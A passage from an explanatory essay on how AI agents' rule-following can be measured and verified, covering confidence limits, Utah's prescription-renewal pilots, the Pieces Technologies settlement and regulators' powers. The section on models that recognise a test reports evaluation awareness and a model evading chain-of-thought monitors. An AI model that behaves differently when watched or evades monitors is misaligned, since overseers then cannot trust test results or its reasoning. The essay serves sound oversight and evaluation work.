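| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

A limit of 1.2% means that if the agent's true rate of violations were any higher, 250 tests without a violation would happen less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be lower, or even zero. A single violation raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.9% for 250 tests.

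The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and are independent. Repeated questions are not independent, because an agent that gets a question right once will probably get it right again. A tester who asks 50 questions five times each has 250 answers. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, a standard correction divides 250 by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, which is 3. The 250 answers are then equivalent to about 83 independent tests, which gives a limit of 3.5%.

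The limit also leaves out everything the tester knows apart from the count. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that analysts should include such knowledge, and that using the upper limit to be cautious may backfire in later calculations. For example, a health department that treated 1.2% as the expected error rate might reject an agent that is safer than the overworked clinic it would relieve. Someone who has read the refund tool's code has good reason to believe that its violation rate is far below 3/*n*. Testers usually have no comparable reason to trust a rule in a prompt, so they have to rely mostly on the count.

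### Utah's 250 patients

Utah's first phase covered 250 patients under the signed contract, and the second covers 1,000. If physicians found no unsafe renewals in either phase, the upper limits on the rate of unsafe renewals would be 1.2% and 0.3%. These are the lowest limits the two phases could establish, and they would apply only to errors that the reviewing physicians could see.

They also apply to the whole formulary of about 190 drugs. Spread evenly, 250 renewals would give each drug one or two. The upper limit is 95% after one clean renewal and 78% after two, so the phase would provide almost no evidence about any particular drug. Patients request some drugs much more often than others. A common drug with 25 clean renewals would have a limit of 11%, but many of the rest might have no renewals.

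Utah's later rule, which requires 250 filled prescriptions in each medication group, is a clear improvement. If the groups are the nine classes in the contract, each class has about 21 drugs on average, and each drug would get about 12 renewals. The limit for a single drug would still be 22%. To lower it to 1.2% for every drug, physicians would have to review about 47,500 renewals.

That would be excessive, because many possible errors have nothing to do with the drug. If the system misreads a photo of a label, it probably does so about equally often for a statin and a blood pressure pill, so renewals of all drugs are evidence about how often this happens. But they aren't evidence about how the system handles dangers specific to one drug, such as bleeding with apixaban. To test that, Doctronic could run a few hundred simulated patients who mention the warning signs in different words, and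 count how often the system sends the case to a physician. This would be cheaper and safer than waiting for real patients with those symptoms.

A published pass mark does not remove the uncertainty. In Legion Health's pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, so Legion could pass with four disagreements. That would be a disagreement rate of 1.6% in the sample, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.6%.

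### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Some vendors advertise error rates far lower than these. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, advertised that fewer than 0.001% of its outputs contained a "critical" hallucination and fewer than one in 100,000 (the same rate) a "severe" one, according to Healthcare Dive. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces patient data in real time, according to the Office of the Texas Attorney General. The attorney general alleged that the figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived the hospitals, and settled with the company in September 2024.

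To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 outputs contain a severe error, a company would need to review 299,572 outputs and find none. If reviewers found one, the company would need to review about 474,000 in total. Reviewers also miss errors. If they noticed only half of the severe ones, 300,000 reviews that found none would support a limit of only one in 50,000.

Pieces had plenty of summaries to check. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had recently announced more than 5.4 million, which at the advertised limit could have contained up to 54 severe errors. Reviewing them is the difficult part, because a clinician who needed three minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record would spend 15,000 hours on 300,000 of them, or about eight years of full-time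 work.

A company could have software pick out suspicious summaries and let clinicians read only those. It would then need to measure how many severe errors the software misses, which again means having people read a large sample of the summaries it passed. Counting complaints from doctors would take less work but would leave out every error that nobody noticed or reported.

The settlement took the form of an "assurance of voluntary compliance". Its main terms concern how Pieces describes its products:

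- Advertisements that use such metrics must clearly disclose what the metrics mean. As an alternative, the company can have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.
- Pieces must tell customers about known limitations of its products and about misuses that could make the output less accurate or harm people.
- The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces can ask the attorney general to end it after one.

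Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces said its settlement was not financial. The company told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, and no court decided who was right.

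The first term helps because the rate depends heavily on how "severe" is defined. If it means an error that would probably kill a patient, one in 100,000 is believable, but that definition leaves out many errors a doctor would want to know about. According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, the duty to define metrics applies to all of the company's advertising. But a definition alone does not show that the number is correct. The audit is only an alternative, so Pieces could comply without an outsider checking any summaries. A hospital would do better to ask how many outputs qualified people have reviewed and how many severe errors they found.

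### Models that recognise a test

Large samples are less reassuring if the model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Developers have seen signs for some time that models recognize tests. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers it suspected a test and would prefer them to be honest about it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, covers a much stronger model. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Mowshowitz expects OpenAI's future models to always be aware of a test unless the company changes course. His forecast goes beyond the finding, but he also points out that the earlier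 model was already highly aware, sometimes without saying so, which means a tester cannot rely on the model to reveal its suspicion.

When OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, it warned in the change log that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to the confidence limit above, which covers only behaviour under conditions like those of the test.

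Awareness of a test does not prove that a model behaves better because of it, and these findings come from a developer's safety evaluations rather than from customer support. A support agent may have little reason to suspect a tester's ordinary complaint about a kettle. But a customer called "Test User", with order number 12345 and a perfectly worded request, is easy to recognize as invented. Testers can use realistic names and orders, copy the style of real messages and spread their questions over several weeks. They can also compare the agent's violation rate in tests with its rate in a random sample of real conversations of the same kind. A much lower rate in tests would be a warning that the tests may understate how often the agent violates the constraint in real use.

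Rules in code are the exception. If the refund tool rejects late orders, it makes no difference whether the model suspects a test.

### What regulators can demand

Regulators can do several things that a customer can't, and most of these powers are older than generative AI.

One check is to ask the company to substantiate its advertising. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had shown the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and its order barred Workado from making such claims without competent and reliable evidence. A claim that an agent "only answers from official policy" is also factual. State attorneys general have similar powers, and one has used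 them against Pieces.

Regulators can also demand documents without first accusing anyone. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to young users. Auditors of public bodies can demand records in much the same way. New York's comptroller could recalculate the accuracy of the MyCity chatbot because the auditors had the city's records.

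A contract can add further duties. Under its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic must send the office a monthly report with the numbers of renewals accepted and denied, the rates at which physicians agreed, user complaints and excerpts from a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm to a patient's health that it learns was caused by a renewal. If Doctronic misses an obligation, the office can require fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and it can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Doctronic needs written approval to mention the agreement in its advertising, which gives the office some control over how the company describes the pilot. However, Doctronic supplies the random sample itself, and the office would have better evidence if it chose the case numbers.

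In the EU, national market surveillance authorities check products after they go on sale. Under the AI Act, they can demand a high-risk system's documentation and, if other ways of checking the system have proved insufficient, its source code. For systems listed in Annex III, this power will have little practical effect until the main obligations for those systems begin to apply in December 2027.

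Financial regulators supervise a firm's daily operations, whatever it advertises. FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokerage firms, requires each firm to have a system for supervising its business. In a June 2024 notice, it reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool.

FINRA's 2021 case against Robinhood, a trading app, shows how this works for automated decisions. Robinhood used "approval bots" to decide which customers could trade options, with little oversight by its staff. According to FINRA, the bots approved customers whose information was illogical, such as people under 21 who claimed more than three years of experience with options. Robinhood agreed to pay about $70 million over this and several other failings, without admitting or denying the findings. The bots were algorithms that predated LLM agents, so the case also shows that a rule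 in code can run exactly as written and still check too little.

Finally, a regulator can require notice of changes. Doctronic needs the office's written approval to depart from the proposal in its contract, and the parties have since changed how they count the first 250 cases. But the clause covers only the text of the proposal, so a new language model that fitted the same description might not need approval, even though it could make different decisions. A better clause would list the changes that require notice, including changes to the model, the prompt, the formulary and any threshold for sending a case to a physician. From January 2027, Colorado will require developers of the systems its law covers to report significant updates.

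Requiring approval for every edit would discourage deployers from fixing mistakes quickly. The US Food and Drug Administration has a compromise for medical devices. A maker can get advance approval for a plan that sets out which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Changes within the plan then need no new application.

### Trade secrets and cost

Deployers object, with some reason, that inspections could expose their trade secrets. A prompt or a set of procedures may have taken months to develop, and the code often belongs to the vendor, so the deployer may have no right to show it to anyone. Publishing the details can also help attackers. Anyone who knew that the filter at the clinic in Hamm suppressed only one word could have steered the chatbot towards another.

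Most of this is a reason to keep inspections confidential rather than to forgo them. EU authorities must protect the secrets they see, and an auditor of the kind Pieces could have chosen can confirm a result without publishing the method. Utah's contract treats Doctronic's application as a protected record, but the agreement itself, including the proposal, is public. Deployers can solve the ownership problem by writing a right of inspection into the contract when they buy the agent. If a vendor refuses, the deployer can still test the agent from outside, but it should not tell the public that a rule is enforced in code it has not seen.

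The objection about cost is stronger for small organisations. Simulated conversations are cheap to run, but people have to check at least some of the results. Checking 1,000 conversations at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, which a shop with five employees cannot spare after every update. Its vendor could run the general tests once per version for all its customers and publish the results. The shop would then only have to test its own policy, starting with the few questions where a wrong answer would cost a customer money.

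A deployer can also make a narrower claim. Supporting "Our agent always follows our refund policy" takes thousands of tests, and the claim may still be false. The deployer could instead say, "Our system cannot pay a refund after 30 days, but the assistant can make mistakes, so please check your order page." It can check this by inspecting the refund tool and running about a dozen tests.
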